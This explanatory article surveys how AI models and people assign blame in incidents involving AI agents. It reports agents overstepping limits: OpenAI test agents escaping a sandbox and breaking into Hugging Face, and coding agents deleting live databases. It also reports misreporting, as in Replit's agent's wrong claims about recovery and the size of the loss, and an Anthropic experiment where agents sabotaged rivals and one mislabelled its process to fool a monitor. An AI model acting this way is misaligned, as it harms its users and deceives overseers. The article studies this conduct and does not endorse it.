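# How AI models assign blame in incidents involving other AI systems

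## What does it mean for a language model to assign blame?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of work that can go wrong, and they also do much of the work of finding out why it did. A model assigns blame when it judges that some actor is at fault for a bad outcome. It may do so in a sentence of an incident report, in a score, or by picking one name from a list. The actors it judges can include people, companies, other AI systems and sometimes an earlier run of the same model. It is an open question whether models hold all of these to the same standard.

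An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. A *monitor* is a model that reads an agent's actions and rates or flags them, usually while the agent is still working. An *auditor* is a model that reads the record after a failure and names who or what caused it. Auditors often produce an *incident narrative*, a written account of what went wrong, who did what, and why. Much of the worry about fairness arises because the same model can serve as agent, monitor and auditor.

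### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) through flaws in a server that supplied software packages. They also used that server as a message board, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

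Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a monitoring system built on a language model helped flag the intrusion, and that staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. At that point, Hugging Face's auditors could establish much of what had happened without knowing whose model had attacked the company or whom to hold responsible.

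People made decisions too. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. So the candidates for blame include the agents, the on-call staff, whoever left the monitors off, the maker of the package server, and Hugging Face, whose data-processing code had vulnerabilities.

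The second case is smaller. On April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it did the damage with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Several accounts of the deletion exist, and they put the weight in different places:

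- The agent, asked why it had done it, wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*.
- PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems, as TechSpot reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let one call wipe a database and its backups without any confirmation.
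- Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the agent had decided on the deletion by itself, using an access token it found on the user's machine. But Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's design had not made it obvious which kind of token to pick, and that its programming interface deleted at once while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo.
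- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), traces the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

All four could be accurate. They differ in which causes they pick out, and wording alone can do a lot of that work.

### Cause, fault and blame

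A cause of an accident is something without which the accident would not have happened, but fault requires more. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans in three tests from negligence law before asking them to judge accidents involving AI as mock jurors. The tests were whether the harm would have happened without the party, whether the party took less care than a reasonable one would have, and whether it could have foreseen the harm. A party can therefore cause harm without being at fault, if it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm.

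In ordinary language, "responsible" can mean that something caused an outcome or that it is to blame for it. OpenAI's technical report describes one model as "responsible for much of the activity", which is a statement about cause, but a reader could easily take it as blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the sense that matters for blame, being accountable for something, from responsibility as a role and responsibility as a basic moral capacity.

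*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a "path model" of how people get from a bad event to blame. The observer notices that an event broke some norm and asks whether anyone caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether the act was intentional, and what the observer considers next depends on the answer.

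For an intentional act, the observer considers the actor's reasons and assigns less blame the better they justify the act. For an unintentional act, the observer asks whether the actor had an *obligation* to prevent the event, for instance because of a job, and the *capacity* to do so, which means being able both to foresee the event and to stop it. In the model, an actor who lacked either the obligation or the capacity gets no blame for an accident, however much they contributed to causing it. In these terms, Crane's statement that PocketOS did not realise the token could reach live data is a claim about capacity.

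Malle and colleagues add that blame needs *warrant*. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" as a comment on an action, but not as a reason for blaming a person. Readers of a machine-written report can therefore look for claims about causation, intention, obligation and capacity, and compare each with the log. Experiments on language models study blame as a judgement, since that is what appears in the output, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers consider blame primarily an emotion.

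The path model predicts fairly well which party people will blame more, but it predicts poorly how much blame each party will get. Nguyen and colleagues turned its steps into yes/no questions about the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI, and ranked the parties by the answers. When both parties in a pair had caused the harm by accident, the one with more of the two attributes, obligation and capacity, received at least as much fault in 84.0% of pairs, against 57.6% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs (26.9% by chance). A test that treats one exact percentage as the correct answer therefore requires more precision than people show.

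Whether an AI system can be a culprit at all is unsettled. Malle and colleagues reserve blame for actors who can understand norms, remember them and adjust their behaviour to them. American tort law excludes AI systems because they are not legal persons. But 36% of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave some fault to the AI itself in at least one accident. When the researchers removed that option, the AI's share often did not go to the company behind it. In 71 of 97 such cases, at least part of it went to the victim or the user. Some of this is arithmetic, since everyone's percentage rises when one party is removed, but 26 of 95 cases showed a larger shift than this would produce.

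Intention is probably the hardest step to apply. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's position that its models had no malicious intent, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet one agent's written reasoning, published by OpenAI, includes "This is arguably unauthorized", followed shortly by "Yet goal solution". Whether the agents acted intentionally depends largely on which event is being judged. They pursued access to Hugging Face's servers step by step, so the break-in looks intentional, and under the path model blame for it depends on their reasons. Harm to Hugging Face was apparently not part of their goal, so blame for the harm depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

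### The deleted database

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a small software company tells a coding agent to clear out the old data before Monday. The agent finds a database with an uninformative name, assumes it holds leftover test data and issues a command to delete it. Company rules require a second agent to approve such commands. The second agent sees the command and a one-line reason, "removing unused test data", and approves it. The command succeeds because, months earlier, an engineer gave the coding agent credentials with access to everything in the company's account. The database held live customer records, and the hosting provider offers no way to undo the deletion. A third model reads the logs and writes the incident report.

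| Possible culprit | Evidence for blame | Evidence against blame |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | It issued the command, and it could have looked for recent customer activity first. | The instruction did not say which data was old, and the agent followed the approval rule. |
| Approving agent | Its job was to stop bad deletions. | It saw one command and a false reason, and had no access to the database. |
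| Engineer | Narrower credentials existed, and the command would have failed with them. | The engineer asked for no deletion and expected the approval step to catch mistakes. |
| Manager | A precise instruction would have left nothing to guess. | The request was an ordinary one, and nobody had told the manager that the agent could reach live records. |
| Company and hosting provider | The company kept no separate backup, and the provider deletes immediately. | Neither chose this deletion, and the provider's documentation explains how deletion works. |

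Every row lists a cause, since the records would probably have survived if any one of them had been different. Nobody meant to destroy customer records, so how much blame each party deserves depends on its obligations and its capacity to meet them. The coding agent and the engineer deserve the most blame because each had a duty of care and an easy way to meet it. The approving agent had the clearest duty but little means of carrying it out, and a report that blamed it alone would be hard to defend. This ranking is sensitive to details. If the approving agent could have queried the database and didn't bother, it deserves as much blame as the other two.

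### Three biases from social psychology

*Self-serving bias* means judging one's own failures more leniently than the evidence warrants, typically by crediting oneself for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The third model would show this bias if it were the same model as the coding agent and emphasized the vague instruction for that reason. *In-group bias* means judging members of one's own group more leniently than outsiders for the same conduct. For a language model, the group might be models from the same developer, or all AI systems, with the engineer as the outsider. *Actor-observer asymmetry* means blaming circumstances when one is the actor and blaming the actor when one is an observer. A model might stress the unclear request when it plays the coding agent and the agent's carelessness when it plays the reviewer.

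These are hypotheses about models, and the human evidence behind them is uneven. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 69 studies that found self-serving bias to be moderate and dependent on conditions. The evidence for actor-observer asymmetry is weaker. Malle and Knobe report a meta-analysis of 173 studies in which the average effect was close to zero (between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations), although textbooks had long treated the asymmetry as firmly established. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models, arguing that a role such as executor or reviewer can shape how a model reasons about failure as well as what it does. This may well be right, since a model could have an asymmetry that people mostly lack, but it needs evidence from models.

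*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of agents running the model Llama-3.3-70B. The members of each pair took risks together and then rated their own share of the credit or blame. People claimed more credit after a success than blame after a failure. On average, the more cautious partner in human pairs took 0.469 of the credit but only 0.300 of the blame. The agents' gap was smaller, but this result is hard to interpret because they chose the exact midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. They may have been less biased, or they may only have been less inclined to take a position.

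### When unequal blame is biased

Suppose the third model's report puts half the blame on the engineer and a fifth on the coding agent. This unequal split might be correct. The engineer may have known how far the credentials reached and had both the authority and the responsibility to narrow them. The agent may have known none of this. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people blame those in higher positions more for bad outcomes, because more is expected of them. The agent can also deserve more blame than the engineer. If it can read all of the provider's documentation in seconds, it has less excuse for not knowing that deletion is permanent.

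*Audit Without Verification* (2026) contains a good example of unequal blame that looked like bias but wasn't. Its experiments passed work along a chain of agents, planted a defect at one link and measured how often agents attributed the fault correctly. In some versions, the agents belonged to different companies and seemed to protect their own company. With six companies in the chain, GPT agents were right 6.1% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 37.2% when it came from another. For Claude agents, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%.

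The researchers then checked whether an agent's position in the chain explained the pattern. With six companies, the agent whose "own company" is at fault sits at the link where the defect enters. It sees the defect in its incoming material and so attributes it to someone upstream. In chains with only one company, where there was no outsider to accuse, accuracy one step from the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect entered. At matched positions, accuracy was similar with one company and with three (97.7% and 97.6% in one position, 16.4% and 17.3% in another). The researchers concluded that the pattern came from what the agents could see, not from agents excusing their own companies.

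A claim of bias therefore needs a standard of comparison. Researchers can plant a failure, so that they know its true origin, and check the model's blame against it. They can also use a *label swap*, which keeps the incident fixed and changes only who is said to have acted. An equal split is not a valid standard, because an auditor that always divided blame evenly would be unfair to the manager in the database case, who had little chance of foreseeing the loss.

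Label swaps between a person and a machine are hard to interpret. If "the engineer" becomes "the coding agent" and nothing else in the text changes, a reader will still assume different knowledge, powers and duties, and may reasonably blame the two differently. A difference in blame is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the text states what the actor knew, could do and was supposed to do. Swaps between AI systems have less of this problem. Suppose an auditor blames a coding agent less after learning that the agent runs on the auditor's own model. If the log is unchanged and the text states the agent's knowledge, powers and duties, little justifies the difference.

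## How does an incident narrative carry blame?

Scores and named culprits are fairly easy to compare across a label swap. Incident narratives are harder to compare because a writer can imply that one party is at fault without using the word "fault" or writing anything false. The blame comes from choices that look stylistic, such as the verb, the subject of the sentence and where the story begins.

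### Wording that assigns fault

An *agentive* description makes the actor the subject of a verb that acts on an object, as in "the agent deleted the records". A *non-agentive* description reports the same change without an actor, as in "the records disappeared". A passive sentence such as "the records were deleted" falls in between, because it implies that somebody deleted them but lets the writer leave out who. The choice of subject matters even when every version names an actor. "The agent used the engineer's credentials" and "the engineer gave the agent credentials" are both true of the deleted database, but the first leads the reader to start by blaming the agent, and the second the engineer.

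Words for mental states probably affect blame more, since they bear on intention and capacity, which are both factors in Malle and colleagues' path model. "The agent ignored the warning" implies that the agent noticed the warning and disregarded it. "The agent misread the warning" describes an honest mistake. "The agent did not act on the warning" leaves both possibilities open, and is often all that a log can support. An agent's written reasoning sometimes supports a more specific description, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

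The writer also decides where to begin and whom to include, and readers can hardly blame someone the account leaves out. If an account of the deleted database begins with the deletion command, the engineer who handed out the credentials months earlier becomes background or is left out. Writers can also omit an actor by using a noun, as in "after approval", which leaves out the agent that approved.

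Hedging is harder to judge because the uncertainty is often real. A user of Replit, a platform for building apps with an AI agent, posted a hedged message from the agent under the title *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*. The agent had written that the user's data "appears to have been lost during the database migration process". It hedged, used the passive voice and named a process instead of an actor. But the post does not establish who caused the loss, so the vagueness may have been honest. A better warning sign is uneven hedging, where the writer is tentative about one party and definite about another on evidence of the same quality.

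### Effects on human readers

The best-known experiments on agentive wording concern a restaurant fire. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs. Smith, whose napkin touches a candle as she gets up from dinner. Half read that she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, and half read that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. The two versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Readers of the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.01 for the others, and wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, against $689.

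In a second study, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had scored Mrs. Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The panel's score had the largest effect, with the average payment rising from $426 at the lowest score to $974 at the highest. But students still set a higher average payment after reading the agentive version ($731) than the non-agentive one ($578). So wording can influence the penalty even when readers have already been told how much someone is to blame.

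The students may have been judging sensibly, since "she toppled the candle" states that she caused the fall, "the candle toppled" leaves the cause open, and they had nothing else to go on. Fausey and Boroditsky's third study partly answers this objection. It used an event that nearly all of its 589 online participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some participants only read about it, and others also watched the video, before or after reading. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 38.8% of the blame on average and attributed 33.9% to chance. Those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30.5% and attributed 42.9% to chance. Watching the video made no detectable difference to the effect. If this holds for incident reports, a narrative's wording may still influence readers who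 also have the log.

The effect has held up in English, but its size may not be the same everywhere. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the two restaurant studies with a large American sample and confirmed the original findings. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the proposed payment. None of these studies tested the passive voice, which Fausey and Boroditsky excluded as a different contrast. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) examined more than 22,000 accounts written by people and found that the use of passives differed with the verdict on who was to blame.

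Fausey and Boroditsky found that in trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, 77% of cases whose records contained "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 57% of those with "it burned". The phrase may have swayed the court, or people may have used it more often when the defendant really had started the fire. There is evidence for the second possibility too. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional used more agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs tended to assign more financial responsibility. Wording therefore also reflects what the writer believes, so it is worth coding in model-written text.

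News reports of traffic crashes are closer to incident reports than a story about a napkin is. *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) tested how the wording of such reports affects readers. Focusing the text on the driver instead of the person they hit cut blame for the victim by 30%, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists adapted from the study. Describing the crash as one of many, with local data and details of the setting, helped readers see other causes and raised their support for crosswalks and lower speeds.

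Some of the edits were small. In an example from Rutgers' *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), "A pedestrian was hit and killed" gained the words "by a car", though the revised sentence still doesn't mention the driver. Goddard and colleagues also warn reporters about counterfactuals. Mentioning that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk suggests that using one would have prevented the death, so a reporter should check whether there was a crosswalk to use. Similarly, "the agent did not ask for confirmation" is fair only if the agent had some way to ask.

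### Language models on traffic accidents

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*, Oguz (2025) studied how language models assign blame, using 144 versions of a short news item in which a driver hits a tree and is killed or paralysed. In each version the driver was speeding, looking at a phone or short of sleep. Oguz also varied the driver's age and gender, the city, and whether the trip was private or a food delivery. The thesis uses "victim-blaming" as safety research does, to mean blaming the person in the accident and overlooking the system around them.

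GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 read every version and answered three questions in a row. The first asked how similar accidents could be prevented, and by whom. About 90% of the suggestions were for parties other than the driver, such as governments, employers and technology companies. The second asked who was "the most responsible". For private trips, the models named the driver in all 144 answers. For deliveries, they named the company in 100 of 144. They always blamed the company when the delivery driver had fallen asleep after a 16-hour shift, and usually blamed the driver when the cause was a phone.

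Age, gender and country made little difference. Severity mattered in one part of the data. When a delivery driver had been distracted, DeepSeek blamed the company in nine of 12 fatal crashes but the driver in 11 of 12 non-fatal ones. The numbers are small, but the driver's conduct was the same in both.

Oguz concludes that the models do not show traditional victim-blaming, but shift blame according to context and adapt their analysis to the question. The second conclusion seems too harsh. A careful human expert would also list many parties when asked "How could this be prevented?" and name one when asked "who is most responsible?", because the questions are different. The change in blame between private and delivery trips is also partly justified, since an employer that allows a 16-hour shift has done something blameworthy.

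A simpler reading of the result is that the models chose culprits from the actors each story mentioned. The private stories mention only the driver, while the delivery stories also bring in an employer through a deadline or a long shift. Both models could name governments and road authorities when asked about prevention, but they didn't pick them as culprits. This would be expected if leaving an actor out of an account protects that actor. It is only indirect evidence about incident narratives, though, because the models were choosing a culprit from a text someone else had written, and none of the candidates was an AI system.

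The third question asked for responsibility ratings from 1 to 5 at six levels, from government policy down to individual actors. The ratings agreed with the named culprit in all 288 cases. Oguz notes that asking the questions in sequence may have influenced the ratings, since each model had already named a culprit.

### The Replit confession

In July 2025, during a "code freeze" when nothing was supposed to change, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. The agent gave two different accounts. It first reported, without naming an actor, that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data" (Hackaday, 2025). Lemkin then asked whether the agent had "deleted our entire database without permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code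 freeze*. The agent agreed, and from then on it was the subject of nearly every verb. For example, it wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025).

The second account is much more forthcoming, and its central admission is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Several other parts are wrong or doubtful:

- **Recovery.** The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and it restored the data, as Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports. Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, according to The Stack. Hackaday nevertheless told its readers that no rollback existed and everything was lost.
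- **The scale of the loss.** The agent wrote of "months" of work. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, puts the project at nine days and somewhat over 100 hours. This error made the agent look worse.
- **The motive.** The agent wrote that it ran a database command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty", according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Nothing in the coverage supports panic as a cause. The order of events is also odd: if the database already appeared empty, the command does not explain why.

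The confession also attributes none of the loss to Replit's design. Masad announced afterwards that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a planning-only mode in which the agent could not change live code. Apparently the freeze had been an instruction to the agent with nothing to enforce it. Under the path model, Replit had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent this kind of loss. Neither of the agent's accounts would lead a reader to blame Replit, because the first leaves it unclear who was at fault and the confession blames only the agent.

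Lemkin's questions probably shaped the confession. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke points out that Lemkin had "really laid into" the agent and asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. When asked to score the severity of its behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100. An answer to a user's leading question is weaker evidence about what happened than a confession from a model trained to admit misconduct. The phrase that made the headlines was "I panicked", which, unlike the agent's admission that it ran the command, could not be checked against a log.

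The PocketOS agent's confession also came in reply to a question. The company's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the confession listed the safety rules the agent had broken.

### Agents that assumed sabotage

Agents also write about the motives of other agents. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to port the same Python backend, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs of four hours each.

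The orders were incompatible, so each agent found that something kept undoing its work. Anthropic reports that all the models it tested quickly assumed the others were impeding them on purpose. They retaliated by disabling each other's accounts, writing scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and planting malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its own program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone, and an auditor who trusted that label would blame the wrong agent.

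When the agents first inferred sabotage, they went beyond their evidence. An agent that sees its work overwritten can tell that somebody caused this, and perhaps that it was deliberate, but not that the other party wants it to fail. Here the other party was also carrying out an order. But the accusation soon became more accurate, because agents that believed they were being sabotaged began to sabotage others. A narrator who starts in the second hour could truthfully report deliberate attacks by every rival, while one who starts with the three instructions would put much of the blame on whoever issued them.

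Some agents did revise their view and recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They removed their malicious code, apologised in files or in notes attached to their code changes, and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a background program.) With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

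Those percentages describe how the conflicts ended. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents described a rival as hostile, or in what words, and it quotes only selected passages. The experiment shows that models can infer malice from interference, but not whether they would have judged people more charitably, because every rival was a copy of the same model.

### Two accounts of the deleted database

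The two accounts below describe the hypothetical case in which a coding agent deletes live customer records. Both use the same facts and would pass as ordinary incident reports.

> **Account A.** The coding agent found a database with an uninformative name. It ignored the risk that the records were live. It gave the approving agent a false reason and deleted the database. The company lost its customer records.

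> **Account B.** An engineer gave the coding agent access to everything in the company's account. Months later, a manager asked the agent to clear out old data, without saying which data was old. The agent understood this to include what appeared to be test data. After approval, the command ran and the records disappeared.

| Clause | Device | Where blame moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** The coding agent found a database | The story starts after the instruction and the credentials. | Away from the manager and the engineer |
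| It ignored the risk | The verb implies that the agent noticed the risk. The log shows only a wrong assumption. | Towards the coding agent |
| It gave the approving agent a false reason | The reason was false, but the agent believed it. Without that detail it reads like a lie. | Towards the coding agent, away from the approving agent |
| and deleted the database | Agentive verb, with no mention of the approval. | Towards the coding agent |
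| The company lost its customer records | The company appears only as a victim, though it kept no separate backup. | Away from the company |
| **B:** An engineer gave the coding agent access | The story starts months earlier, with a person as the subject. | Towards the engineer |
| a manager asked the agent to clear out old data | Agentive verb, with a second person as the subject. | Towards the manager |
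| without saying which data was old | A counterfactual: the manager could have said. | Towards the manager |
| The agent understood this to include what appeared to be test data | "Understood" makes the guess sound reasonable, and "appeared" suggests that anyone would have made it. | Away from the coding agent |
| After approval, the command ran | A noun replaces the approving agent, and the command becomes the subject. | Away from both agents |
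| and the records disappeared | Non-agentive verb. | Away from everyone, including the hosting provider |

The coding agent is the subject of four of the five clauses in Account A and one of the six in Account B. Account A mentions neither the engineer nor the manager. Two coders might disagree about some rows. "Understood", for example, could be a neutral report of the agent's reasoning. "Ignored" is the easiest to correct, since "did not check whether the records were live" fits the log and still holds the agent responsible for a failure. The omissions are harder to catch because no sentence in Account A is wrong about the engineer.

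This kind of coding could show whether a model writes differently about machines and people. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* does something similar with tweets about AI incidents, coding who gets the blame and why. It found that people often hold AI systems accountable for bad outcomes but judge humans by their intentions. But people wrote those tweets, and the incidents differed. None of these studies codes a model's accounts of the same incident with the AI and human culprits swapped, so they don't show whether a model that writes "the agent ignored the risk" would write "the engineer overlooked it" if the log named an engineer instead.

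## Do models blame machines more or less than people for the same harm?

It is easier to study whether a model would be harsher on the coding agent or the engineer with ratings than with written reports, and most of the evidence consists of ratings. Many of these ratings come from people, and they are relevant because models learn from human writing. But people don't consistently blame machines more or less than each other, so their ratings don't provide a clear first guess about models. The few experiments on models also have mixed results.

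### How people judge machines

In studies of car crashes, people usually blame the machine more. Liu and Du (2022) gave 325 Chinese participants a news report about a semi-automated car that killed a pedestrian. Some read that the human driver had caused the crash, others that the automated driving system had. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and reports average blame of 7.42 out of 10 for the driver and 7.92 for the system and its manufacturer. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants judged six crashes with either a human or an autonomous system driving, and blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of them. In the sixth they blamed the human much more, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how easily the human could have foreseen the danger.

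The result changes when a person and a machine are involved in the same accident. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a survey of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human driver more than the car for crashes in which both made mistakes.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, moved away from cars. Their British and American participants read about a user and an AI system who between them hacked people's bank accounts, and rated each party's blame on its own scale from 0 to 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, people blamed the AI more. When the user ordered the hacking, they blamed the user more. Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. This allows a comparison of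 an AI and a human in the same role:

| Role in the story | Blame when an AI has the role | Blame when a human has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other party to hack bank accounts | 57.3 | 86.8 |
| Hacks the accounts on that order | 47.5 | 87.1 |
| Asks the other party only to make money | 25.9 | 49.7 |
| Chooses hacking as the way to make money | 73.8 | 93.9 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was largest, at about 40 points, for carrying out an order to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous. That would make this gap fairly sensible, because a person can refuse a criminal order and participants may have doubted that the AI could.

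Two further experiments varied who else was in the story. Adding a developer who had released the AI despite knowing the danger, or without testing for it, lowered the user's blame but hardly changed the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts also lowered the user's blame. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. If auditors behave like these participants, a log that lists many separate AI components could lead them to blame the people involved less.

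### Why the human results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from mixing two comparisons. An experimenter can compare the AI with the other party in the same story, or use a label swap to compare it with a human who does the same thing in another version. People blamed the AI that chose hacking more than they blamed its user, but less than they blamed a human who made the same choice. An incident report mostly needs the first comparison, because it has to divide blame among the parties in one log.

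This can't explain the car crashes, where machines were often judged more harshly in a label swap too. One likely reason for the difference is that the crashes were accidents and the hacking was deliberate. After an accident, people ask what the driver should have been able to avoid, and they may expect more of a machine built for driving. When a crime is deliberate, people ask whose decision it was, and they more readily credit a human with a decision.

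The wording of the question probably also matters. Liu and Du's participants rated the driving system and its manufacturer together as one party, but rated the human driver alone. Someone who blamed only the manufacturer would still have given a high score. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, so some of the extra blame for machines may be blame for the companies that make them.

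The difference in blame can disappear when a story makes clear who broke a rule. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. People blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the effect did not differ between humans and machines. But uncertainty about the facts doesn't seem to be the only reason people treat the two differently, because the gap was large in Carro and Lagnado's stories, where hacking bank accounts was clearly wrong.

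Earlier studies of how people assign blame have had mixed results. In a healthcare study, people blamed humans and AI systems about equally, while in an agricultural study, a robot received less blame than a human or a corporation for the same decision. There is therefore no single human bias for a model to learn from human writing.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People also differ in how much of a mind they see in an AI system, and this may affect whom they blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo showed 180 participants cases based on real incidents, such as an AI that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. Participants rated how far the AI could do things such as plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions, then divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale went with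 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. Because the shares had to total 100%, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for at least one other party, but the programmer's and the government's shares did not reliably fall.

That study was correlational. In a second study, Joo presented some participants with an AI that had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. This raised the AI's perceived mind only from 2.31 to 3.03 on the seven-point scale. Joo concludes from the research as a whole that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people blame it more.

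Nguyen and colleagues found a much weaker link. Their participants' tendency to fault the AI correlated at only about 0.1 with how much planning or feeling they saw in AI systems, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The two results are compatible because Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people use every day. Someone can think that chatbots have no inner life and still treat the AI in a particular story as having made the decision.

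One of Nguyen and colleagues' cases resembled the deleted database incident, and the AI received some fault in 37.1% of the verdicts on it. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35%, reasoning that the AI could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it. Neither participant mentioned the AI having a mind, but if Joo is right about the effect on companies, an agent that writes "I panicked" in its confession may be drawing blame away from the firm that built it.

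### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on driverless cars

The closest thing to a direct test on language models is now out of date. In 2023, Chu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions from the human crash studies, treating each new chat as a separate participant.

The first test used Liu and Du's crash scenario, in Chinese, with about 90 chats for each version. GPT-4 rated blame at 8.30 out of 10 for the human driver and 9.01 for the driving system together with its manufacturer, a slightly larger gap than people had shown. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference.

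The models might have read about that experiment in training, so Chu and colleagues also wrote a new case. On a cold and windy day, a vehicle working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid another that suddenly changes lane, and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. They put it to 259 Chinese participants as well as both models:

| Who answered | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the machine driver |
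|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

GPT-4's gap between the two drivers was almost twice the human gap in points, but about five times as large in standard deviations (3.05 against 0.59). The second ratio is larger mostly because GPT-4 gave similar answers from one chat to the next, while people disagreed with each other a lot. The gap in points therefore better shows how differently GPT-4 treated the two drivers.

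In another experiment, the models judged four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as somewhat more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's. But it held the car less responsible than the human in the two accidents with falling trees, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. Americans in the original study had held the car more responsible. In their explanations, the models wrote that a driverless car has no intentions or consciousness, and that its developers and operators should share the responsibility.

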